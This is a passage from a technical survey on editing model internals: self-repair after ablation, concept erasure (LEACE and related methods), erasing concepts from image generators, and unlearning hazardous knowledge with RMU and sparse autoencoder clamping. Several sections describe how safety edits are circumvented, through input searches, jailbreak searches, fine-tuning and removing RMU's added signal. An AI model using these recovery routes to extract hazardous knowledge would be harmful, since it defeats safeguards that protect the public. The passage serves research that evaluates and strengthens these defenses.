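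Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to recover from edits because they are trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network. But DeepMind had trained this model without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair with a much smaller edit and more varied text. They ablated single attention heads in several model families, using up to a million tokens of general text. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly. Later components might make up for a head's loss on one token but hardly at all on another, and ablating a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction.

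Some of this repair happens because models rescale activations to a standard length. Ablating a head usually shortens the final activation, so whatever remains has more influence on the logits after rescaling. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, although they treat the figure as a rough guide.

They traced another part of the recovery to a few MLP neurons that normally counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and these neurons subtract 0.7 in response, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

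### Backups or brakes

In that example, no spare component takes over. The neurons act as a brake on the head and release when it is gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works this way. They had four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then varied the signal s in those neurons from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (the opposite verdict). Within this range, a later component's contribution E to the correct verdict roughly followed a straight line:

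E = b + g·s

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope g clearly different from zero. Of those slopes, 52 were negative, meaning the component supported the verdict less when the signal was stronger. Lines fitted at three values of s also predicted the contributions at values in between.

This can make a component look like a backup that switches on. If b is 0.5 and g is −0.5, the component contributes 0 in the normal model and 0.5 once the signal is gone, both under the same rule. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the true-or-false task. Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on completing a sentence with the right name. Of the ten attention heads that their edit could affect, seven followed a straight line, all with a negative slope. Both tasks measure a single token, so longer answers may work differently.

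Whatever the mechanism, recovery can hide most of an ablation's effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied case in GPT-2 small. When the model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help it choose "Mary". The gap between the logits for the two names is originally 2.57, and ablating all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Ablating those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

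Ablating a backup head in the intact model may change almost nothing, so Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect before and after ablating the main heads, and look for heads whose effect grows. This method scored 0.94 at identifying the eight backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Ablating other sets of three heads that caused similar damage did not reveal the backups. Similarly, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that compensation in an image model depended on what the ablated part had computed rather than on the size of the edit.

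### Opposition from the next layer

Models can also counteract amplification. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers in five of seven model families tend to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes restored part of it by writing in the same direction.

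The response depends on the direction. If an engineer adds a small vector x along certain directions, the next layer adds about k·x, which leaves

x + k·x = (1 + k)x

Where layers opposed each other, many of the strongest directions in the earlier layer's output had a k near −1, so the next layer would cancel an addition along them almost completely. Others had a k near 0.5, so an addition would grow by half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this opposition is one reason steering can need large strengths, since the opposition begins to weaken once a contribution exceeds twice its normal size. They scaled whole layers' contributions and did not test this explanation on steering vectors.

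A steering vector seems to need to persist through many layers to have its intended effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. In all 14 cases, across a Qwen and a Llama model, this eliminated the intended effect unless the subtraction came late in the network.

Ablating a direction at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal, limits this kind of recovery because it also removes anything later layers write back along that direction. The behavior could then return only through other directions. The self-repair experiments mostly ablated components at one place, so their figures may not apply to such an edit.

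### Measuring the effect of an edit

Because of self-repair, a small change after an ablation doesn't prove that the ablated component was unimportant. The 27% drop may likewise understate the role of the 26 latents in restarts. Researchers can check for self-repair by ablating possible backups at the same time, or by holding later components at their original outputs. Rushing and Nanda note that when repair is incomplete, an ablation can often still distinguish important components from unimportant ones, even if it understates their effect.

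A short test can overstate how well steering controls a model. Anyone who read only the first sentence of the probability answer would conclude that the edit had worked. Such restarts were uncommon, though, and other edits have lasted through long answers. In *VERS* (2026), steering a reasoning model against expressing doubt removed 99% to 100% of detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph. In an example from *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), steering only the last token of the prompt made OLMo 3 7B begin with "Sorry" and continue with a refusal. The opening of an answer can therefore be a good guide to the rest for some behaviors, but only tests on whole answers can show which ones. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering toward safer or more harmful behavior, so it is unclear how often a model would recover from such steering.

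None of this evidence shows whether models undo amplification or ablation more. The 3.8% for restarts is a share of answers, while the 70% for the Hydra effect is a share of the drop in a logit, and they come from different models and very different edits. A fair comparison would require amplifying and ablating the same feature in the same model, then measuring how much the model recovers from each edit over complete answers.

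## Erasing a concept: gender in text models, styles in image generators

Ablating a direction removes one signal of a feature, but the rest of the activation may still reveal it. Concept erasure has the stricter goal of editing a representation so that a chosen attribute can no longer be inferred from it. This research began as a way to keep software from relying on gender or race, and its most exact results concern gender in text. Researchers later applied the term to removing artists' styles and other subjects from image generators, where the test is whether the model can still draw them.

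### Projecting gender out of word vectors

Before transformers, many language programs relied on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a 300-dimensional embedding built from Google News articles. The title comes from an analogy the embedding produced. The researchers generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and had ten crowd workers rate each one. At least half of the workers judged the analogy to reflect a gender stereotype in 29 cases.

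To remove the stereotypes, Bolukbasi and colleagues took the difference between the words in each of ten pairs, such as "she" and "he", and found the direction that accounted for most of the variation among these differences. They projected this direction out of every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and left words like "queen" alone. They then adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally close to both.

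By this measure, the neutral words then had no gender bias, but the measure only covers gendered words and the gender direction. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original embedding, excluding words that are gendered by definition. An algorithm given no gender labels sorted the edited vectors into two groups, which matched the words' original gender associations with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 edited words predicted the original association of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

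The bias survived because the projection barely changed how similar most words were to each other. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed this kind of indirect bias, attributing 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. After their edit, "receptionist" dropped out of the five occupations most associated with softball rather than football, but "bookkeeper" stayed.

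### Repeating the projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) uses linear classifiers to find the directions to remove. Its method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict gender, ablates the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats this on what is left until no linear classifier does better than chance.

After 35 rounds on another word embedding, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated words from female-associated ones fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions chosen by hand, from word pairs like those of Bolukbasi and colleagues, lowered it only to 80.7%.

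A small neural network still recovered gender from the edited vectors with 85.0% accuracy. Gender also remained detectable from neighboring words, since the correlation between a profession's original gender association and that of its neighbors fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

Each round also removes a dimension, along with any other information the model stored in it. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds on BERT, an early Google language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. Accuracy at predicting people's professions from short biographies fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

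The method needs so many rounds because a classifier's direction usually differs from the direction between the two groups' averages. Projecting out the classifier's direction therefore leaves part of the difference between the averages, which the next classifier can use. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that projecting out the difference between the averages once hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

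### Why equal averages are enough

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that one projection can suffice, using an exact definition of what it means to hide an attribute. Let X be an activation and Z its class, such as male or female. A linear predictor computes a score b + w·x, while a constant predictor gives the same score for every x. X linearly guards Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant one. A loss is convex if the loss at an average of several scores is never higher than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex.

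The theorem is that X linearly guards Z if and only if every class has the same mean activation. One half of the proof follows directly from convexity. If μ_z is the mean activation of class z, the expected loss L on that class satisfies

E[L(b + w·X, z)] ≥ L(b + w·μ_z, z)

If all the classes have the same mean μ, the right-hand side is the loss of a constant predictor that always gives the score b + w·μ. So no linear predictor can have a lower loss than the best constant predictor.

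For the other half, suppose there are two classes with different means, μ₀ and μ₁, and let p be the share of examples in class 1. The best constant predictor gives every example a probability of p. Adding a small weight vector w to this predictor changes its expected cross-entropy loss by approximately

−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)·w

If w points along μ₁ − μ₀, this change is negative. So whenever the means differ, some linear predictor does better than the best constant.

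### The smallest edit that equalizes them

Many edits make the class means equal. Setting every activation to zero does, but it destroys everything else. Belrose and colleagues looked for the edit that changes activations the least, measured by mean squared distance, among all those that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. Their answer is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean, and W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P projects onto the directions that correlate with the class after whitening, and W⁺ undoes the whitening.

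The formula is easier to read for two classes. If δ = μ₁ − μ₀ and the covariance matrix Σ can be inverted, it becomes

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

LEACE moves every activation along δ, the difference in means, as re-centered ablation does, but by a different distance. That distance depends on the activation's component along δ in ablation and along Σ⁻¹δ in LEACE, which corrects for variation unrelated to the class. The two edits are identical if activations vary equally in all directions.

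An example from the paper has four equally likely activations with two coordinates each. The first coordinate, x₁, is 1 or −1 and is independent of the class. The second is x₁ + 1 in class A and x₁ − 1 in class B.

| Class | Original | After ablation | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| A | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| B | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

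The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so δ = (0, 2) and ablation sets the second coordinate to 0. LEACE subtracts x₂ − x₁, which is exactly the class signal, from the second coordinate, leaving x₁. Both edits make the classes indistinguishable, but ablation moves the points by a mean squared distance of (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2, and LEACE by only 1, because it keeps the part of the second coordinate that the first one predicts.

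### Erasing gender and part of speech

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's representations of the same kind of biographies. The edit removed only one dimension, but afterward a linear classifier could predict gender no better than chance. The accuracy of an existing profession classifier fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. That classifier's gender gap, which compares how often it correctly identifies the profession of women and of men in the same job, fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

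Much of that gap came back when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased representations. Accuracy rose to 78.1%, and the gap rose to 0.158. This is probably due in part to LEACE equalizing the average representations of men's and women's biographies across the whole dataset, but not within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned that gender can be hidden in a whole dataset and still be recoverable among nurses, for example. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also treats guarding an attribute overall and guarding it within each class of a task as separate requirements.

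In their second experiment, Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from language models at every layer. They fitted the edits in order from the first layer, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. They measured the damage as prediction loss in bits per byte of text. The controls were SAL, an earlier method that also equalizes the means but ignores correlations between features, and a random projection that removed the same number of dimensions. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

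| Model | No edit | Random projection | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The models depend on these directions, since erasing random ones had little effect. SAL alone would have overstated this dependence, because it does far more damage while erasing the same attribute.

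LEACE probably overstates it too, at least in the largest Pythia model. With part of speech erased, that model predicted text worse than a method that ignores context, so the edit must have disrupted more than grammar. The random projection can't rule this out, because it matched the edit in the number of dimensions but not in the size of the change.

An attribute can also be easy to read from a layer where it has little effect on the model's predictions. Earlier researchers had found that linear classifiers read part of speech best from BERT's early layers. But when Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer at a time, the model's predictions changed only mildly until layer 8, and changed most at layer 11.

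### What a linear guarantee leaves out

The theorem does not cover nonlinear predictors. Suppose one class has readings of −2 and 2, equally often, and another has −1 and 1. Both average 0, so a linear predictor learns nothing, but the absolute value of the reading identifies the class every time. A transformer can compute the absolute value with two MLP neurons, since max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) = |x|. The next layer could therefore recover an attribute that LEACE has erased.

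Even for linear scores, the guarantee depends on how success is measured. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still rank members of one class above members of another when the class means are equal. For example, if one class always scores 0 and the other scores −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise, both average 0. But given one score from each class, guessing that the lower one came from the second class will be right two-thirds of the time.

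Belrose and colleagues doubted that any edit could prevent every nonlinear probe from detecting an attribute while preserving the rest of the activation, unless researchers knew in detail how the data was produced. In the worst case, a network could encode the attribute much like encryption, and finding it would be as hard as breaking the encryption.

Researchers have nevertheless kept working on nonlinear erasure. *Shielded Representations* (2023) adapts iterative projection by replacing the linear classifier with a neural network and moving each activation according to that network's gradient. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses a learned projection to match the classes' distributions, not just their means. The 2025 paper still describes nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem.

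Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, erase an attribute gradually and track how much useful information is lost as they go. Their method loses less than earlier methods, and the loss is smaller in representations from more capable models, which keep different attributes better separated. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) argues that earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees and that none can also change an attribute to a chosen value.

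### Erasing an attribute or moving one class onto another

For toxicity, it matters which value the concept is set to. A model that can't distinguish toxic text from harmless text isn't necessarily less toxic. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, argue that it might even produce more toxic text, because it has lost the information needed to avoid such text.

They therefore move one class onto the other. The smallest such edit that equalizes the means turns out to be the familiar steering vector, applied only to activations from the unwanted class:

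x' = x + (μ_wanted − μ_unwanted)

This linearly guards the attribute, as LEACE does, because it makes the class means equal, but the two methods put the shared mean in different places. Suppose toxic texts average 4 along some direction, harmless texts average 0, and there are equally many of each. LEACE moves both averages to 2, which makes the harmless texts look more toxic, while steering moves the toxic average to 0 and leaves the harmless texts unchanged.

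Singh and colleagues also derived an edit that matches the spread of the two classes. Along a single dimension, with standard deviations σ, it is

x' = μ_wanted + (σ_wanted / σ_unwanted)(x − μ_unwanted)

They tested both edits on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 harmless prompts, generating 25 short continuations of each. An automatic scorer rated every continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. The worst continuation for each prompt averaged 0.39 without an edit, 0.33 after matching the means, and 0.29 after matching the spread as well. The edits also made the text less natural, raising perplexity from 24.7 to 28.0 and 30.7 respectively. A method that guides the model with additional trained models did better than either edit on both measures, with a toxicity score of 0.21 and a perplexity of 27.2. The comparison didn't include LEACE, so it didn't test the warning that erasure could increase toxicity.

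Erasing and steering have nearly the same goal when used to reduce bias in classification, because the aim is to treat both groups alike. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues moved the representations of men's biographies onto those of women's, then trained a classifier to predict professions. The table shows the resulting gender gap.

| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
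| None | 0.155 | 0.168 | 0.143 |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 0.093 | 0.133 |
| Steering, means matched | 0.141 | 0.094 | 0.139 |
| Steering, means and spread matched | 0.093 | 0.070 | 0.085 |

LEACE and ordinary steering gave almost the same results, as expected, since both equalize only the means. Matching the spread helped considerably and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. It also fixed the problem Gonen and Goldberg had found, since about 52% of each biography's 128 nearest neighbors shared its gender, the rate expected by chance in that dataset.

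However, these steering edits have the practical disadvantage that they require knowing which class an input belongs to, while LEACE applies one formula to every input. For gender, Singh and colleagues trained a small network that predicted the class correctly 96.8% of the time. For toxicity, they edited any activation that was closer to the toxic average than to the harmless one.

Removing information is therefore the right goal when a decision shouldn't depend on an attribute, such as gender in hiring, but not when the model needs that attribute to behave well. For example, a model has to recognize a harmful request to refuse it. This may be why Marshall and colleagues found that more thorough erasure often gave them worse control over refusal.

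### Redirecting a concept in an image generator

Most research on erasure in image generators concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of several dozen steps. At every step, a network predicts the noise in the current image x. It does this once without the prompt, giving ε(x), and once with the prompt c, giving ε(x, c). The generator then exaggerates the difference between them:

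prediction used = ε(x) + α[ε(x, c) − ε(x)], with α above 1

This pushes the image toward what the prompt describes. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, turned the push around. Their method, erased stable diffusion (ESD), trains a copy of the model so that, when the prompt names the unwanted concept, the copy's prediction matches

target = ε(x) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

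where both predictions on the right come from the original model. If the original predicts 2 without the prompt and 3 with it, then η = 1 gives a target of 1. Setting η to 0 would give a target of 2, so the concept's name would simply have no effect. ESD goes past that point, which makes it closer to subtraction than to ablation. It needs only the concept's name and no new images, because the original model supplies the training signal.

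The side effects depend on which weights the training changes. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. Erasing Van Gogh this way removed his style from images whose prompts included his name and barely affected other artists' styles. The other, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers. It also removed aspects of his style from images in other artists' styles, which makes it better suited to erasing content, such as nudity, that can appear without being requested.

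Other erasure methods replace the concept with a fixed substitute, such as a neutral word or an empty prompt. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that choosing a substitute for each erased concept preserves other concepts better than using the same one for all.

A stronger push also causes more damage. *Obliviate* (2026) extends the reversed guidance to generators that build an image piece by piece instead of removing noise. Raising η generally erased more but reduced image quality, gradually in one model and sharply in another. *GRACE* (2026) reports a similar trade-off with timing in diffusion models, where intervening earlier in generation erased the target better but disrupted neighboring concepts.

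### Avoiding a concept or losing the ability to draw it

Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their method, ESD, removes a concept permanently, so that even someone with the model's weights could not get around it. Later work did not bear this out. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), which shares two researchers with the ESD paper, distinguishes two things that erasure might do. Guidance-based avoidance redirects the model away from a concept it could still draw, while destruction-based removal makes images of the concept so unlikely that the model can no longer produce them. A user who simply asks for the concept and gets something else cannot tell which has happened.

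Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Among these, UCE and RECE adjust cross-attention weights by formula. The task vector method trains a model to produce the concept, then subtracts the change in weights. STEREO searches for inputs that bring the concept back and trains the model further. Gradient ascent directly trains the model to make the concept less likely.

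The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased concept after an ordinary prompt, after an automated search for an input that would produce the concept, and after the edited model finished an image that the original model had begun. The last column shows how often the classifier recognized unrelated concepts that the edited model was supposed to keep.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Input search | Partly finished image | Unrelated concepts |
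|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4% | 71% | 62% | 75% |
| ESD-x | 4% | 66% | 55% | 71% |
| RECE | 4% | 58% | 45% | 72% |
| ESD-u | 1% | 32% | 37% | 70% |
| Task vector | 2% | 6% | 6% | 60% |
| STEREO | 0% | 6% | 21% | 53% |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | 3% | 52% |

All seven methods look successful when tested with an ordinary prompt. The other tests show that UCE, ESD-x and RECE mostly taught the model to avoid the concept. This is plausible because these methods change how the model responds to a concept's name, which needn't affect its ability to draw the concept. The methods that resisted recovery best also did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

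That damage makes the best results harder to interpret. A model that draws everything worse will also draw the erased concept worse, so gradient ascent's low figures may partly reflect general decline. The partly finished image also already contains traces of the concept from the original model. But those traces weren't enough on their own, or the models edited by gradient ascent and task vectors would have completed more of the images.

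A method that passes one test can still fail another. Models edited with task vectors resisted the input search but could still fill in the missing part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* recognizably. In some cases, adding noise during generation brought back a concept that the input searches had failed to recover. Lu and colleagues therefore treat avoidance and removal as tendencies rather than strict categories, and recommend using several kinds of test.

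Other researchers have also recovered supposedly erased concepts many times. According to *VisualErase* (2026), newer defenses that train against adversarial prompts resist rewording better, but their resistance is still based on text associated with the concept, and attacks that don't use text can get past it. Ordinary further training may also restore an erased concept. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) observes that most methods are judged on how well they erase a concept and preserve others, with little attention to whether the erasure lasts after fine-tuning for another purpose.

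## Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or abilities. The term first referred to removing the influence of particular training examples, such as data that someone has asked a company to delete. In AI safety, it usually means removing knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. A model that refuses to share such knowledge still has it, so anyone who gets past the refusal can use it. Linear erasure doesn't suit this task well because it hides one labeled attribute, while a hazardous subject consists of many separate facts.

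### The WMDP benchmark

Most tests of hazardous knowledge were private when *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) published 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 1,273 questions on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop.

A public list of dangerous facts would be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge that is close to hazardous, and experts removed any questions that seemed too sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biosecurity questions as a private test. The model they tested scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge.

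Each question has four options, so a successful method should bring accuracy down to about 25% without lowering scores on other subjects. The method uses text about the subject but not the questions themselves. However, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biosecurity questions right. A model can therefore score well above 25% without the knowledge, and an edit can lower the score just by disrupting how the model picks an option.

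### Drowning out a subject

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It needs a set of text on the hazardous subject, for which they used biology papers and passages about hacking, and a set on everything else, for which they used Wikipedia articles.

RMU keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains another copy. Let h_old(x) be the original model's activation on text x at a chosen layer, and h_new(x) the activation in the copy being trained. Let r be a random direction and c a number that sets how far to push. Training minimizes

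forget loss = average of ‖h_new(x) − c·r‖² over hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖² over other text

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss pushes every activation on hazardous text toward the same point, c·r. The retain loss keeps activations on other text close to their original values, and α sets the balance between the two losses. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. Afterward, hazardous text produces a large activation that carries no useful information, and later layers receive little else.

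The first version of the method used a meaningful direction, computed by contrasting prompts that called the model a novice in a subject with prompts that called it an expert. Further tests showed that the direction didn't matter and the effect came from making the activations larger, so Li and colleagues switched to random vectors. RMU therefore removes an ability by adding a signal that drowns out the original activation, which is neither amplifying a wanted feature nor ablating an unwanted one.

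The table shows accuracy before and after RMU in three open chat models. Virology and computer security are the MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous topics.

| Test | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% | 74.8% → 34.0% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% → 28.2% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% |
| All of MMLU | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |
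| College biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
| Virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
| Computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |

Average MMLU accuracy does not reflect a large loss of virology knowledge in two of the three models, which answered introductory questions on the subject no better than chance. Nothing in the training taught the models to keep this knowledge, because the retain loss used general Wikipedia articles, which contain little about where ordinary virology ends and hazardous virology begins. Li and colleagues had also collected ordinary biology and computing texts for the retain loss, but RMU worked better without them.

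RMU also reduced knowledge it was meant to preserve when the subject being removed was harmless. When RMU was used on Zephyr to remove knowledge of international and professional law, accuracy on those subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, and accuracy on jurisprudence, which was meant to be kept, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%.

Some early tests suggested the knowledge was gone. Linear classifiers trained on the edited models' activations did only slightly better than chance at picking the correct answers. An automated search for jailbreaks got past the ordinary Yi model's refusals in under 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the edited one after 2,500. This test used just one prompt per subject, however. Fine-tuning an edited model on the cybersecurity text restored its score. Li and colleagues had designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private and can unlearn a subject just before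 releasing a model to users.

There is also more direct evidence that RMU hides knowledge. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) cites an analysis by Arditi and Chughtai in which removing the added signal restored a significant fraction of the knowledge. The paper also reports that a small Gemma model chose option A on 62% of questions after being edited with RMU, up from 25% before. So some of the fall in WMDP scores may come from disrupted answering rather than lost knowledge.

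### Clamping latents below zero

Farrell and colleagues tried to remove biosecurity knowledge from models by editing sparse autoencoder latents, which would at least show what the edit was acting on. They tested only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options, since guessing would almost never achieve this. In Gemma 2B, this left 172 of the 1,273 questions.

The first experiment used one latent that fires on text about natural selection and adaptation, and one question on that topic. With the latent clamped to 0 whenever it fired, the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99. That probability began to fall when the clamp reached about −10, and at about −20 the model gave a particular wrong answer a probability above 0.99. Scores on unrelated subjects fell only when the clamp went beyond −30.

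Clamping to 0 leaves unrelated text alone, but it was too weak to remove the knowledge, and it isn't clear why. Other latents may carry the same information, or later layers may compensate for the loss, as they do after other ablations. Clamping to −20 didn't make the model ignorant either. The model was confidently wrong, whereas one that no longer knew the answer should be unsure.

To cover more of the subject, Farrell and colleagues clamped 10 to 50 latents at once in Gemma 2 2B, choosing ones that fired often on hazardous biology papers and rarely on Wikipedia. Clamping lowered WMDP scores about as far as RMU did, but it reduced accuracy more on multiple-choice questions in unrelated subjects. It raised prediction loss on ordinary web text less than RMU did.

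They also ran a control that kept the original latents as triggers but pushed the activation along random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the random directions removed much less knowledge and did more damage to ordinary text. In the older Gemma 2B, they worked about as well as the original directions. In that model, the latents seem to have mainly detected the subject, after which any large disturbance to the activation was enough to remove the knowledge, much as in RMU.

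### Acting only when the subject comes up

A latent linked to hazardous biology can also fire on a harmless sentence, where clamping it to a large negative value does needless damage. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the clamp only when a whole passage appears to be about that subject.

They score each latent by its average squared activation on hazardous text divided by the same average on Wikipedia text. From the latents in the top 5%, they keep the 10 to 20 or so that are most active on hazardous text. For a passage x, they then compute

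ρ(x) = share of tokens on which at least one chosen latent fires

and compare it with a threshold, usually the 95th percentile of ρ on Wikipedia passages. If ρ(x) is higher, they clamp all the chosen latents to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise they change nothing. By construction, about 5% of the Wikipedia passages would still trigger the edit.

The table compares methods on Gemma 2 2B. It includes only questions the unedited model got right in every order of the answer choices, so the unedited model scores 100%. For each method, Muhamed and colleagues chose the settings that removed the most knowledge while keeping at least 99% of the score on unrelated subjects.

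| Method | WMDP biosecurity | Unrelated MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 100% |
| Latents clamped wherever they fire | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Latents clamped only in relevant passages | 29.6% | 99.3% |

Much of the improvement comes from the detector. Strongly clamping the same latents without it also removed the hazardous knowledge, but lowered the MMLU score. The MMLU subjects were history, geography, computer science and human aging, so this test couldn't reveal the kind of damage RMU did to virology performance.

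A separate experiment used material that was harder to tell apart. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the Harry Potter books, then tried to remove its knowledge of them without affecting what it knew from a fan encyclopedia about the same stories. The score for the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while the score for the encyclopedia rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. RMU lowered the score for the books only to 32.6. The detector can therefore separate closely related texts, although Gemma's ability to reproduce passages of the books word for word fell by only 45%.

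*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) takes a similar approach with the base version of the same Gemma model. It points out that latents are rarely exactly 0, so a rule that acts on any positive value may act too often.

These edits don't change the weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the clamp, though people who can only send prompts to a company's model have to get past it. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that evaluates 13 unlearning methods, edits made while a model runs preserve its general abilities but may leave the underlying representation intact. Methods that change the weights can severely damage a model's general abilities, and researchers usually judge them by question-and-answer tests, which can miss remaining knowledge.

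### How much knowledge returns

If a relearning test retrains a model on the same facts being tested, a higher score may mean that the model recovered old knowledge or that it learned the facts again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that distinguishes between the two.

They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. An unlearning method has removed this fact if the resulting weights would be no different, apart from chance variation in training, had the true answer been 1949. Formally, if Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer must be zero:

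I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The amount of knowledge left in a real model's weights after unlearning can't be computed, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by experiment. They take a set of facts where knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and divide them into five groups of 157 questions. They apply unlearning to all five groups, retrain the model on four, and test it on the fifth. Retraining on four groups can't teach the facts in the fifth, so if the model answers those questions correctly, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

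They compared each unlearned model with the original model after the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

The main experiments applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient difference (which trains the model to predict unwanted text badly and other text well), and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger set each method's strength so that accuracy on knowledge meant to be kept fell by no more than 5%. They tested the methods on 20th-century events, general MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP cut to 785 questions to remove overlapping facts.

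The recovery rate was above 88% for every method on all three sets. Guessing inflates this figure somewhat. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the unlearned model would still have recovered 27.8 of the 35 points that depend on knowledge, or 79%.

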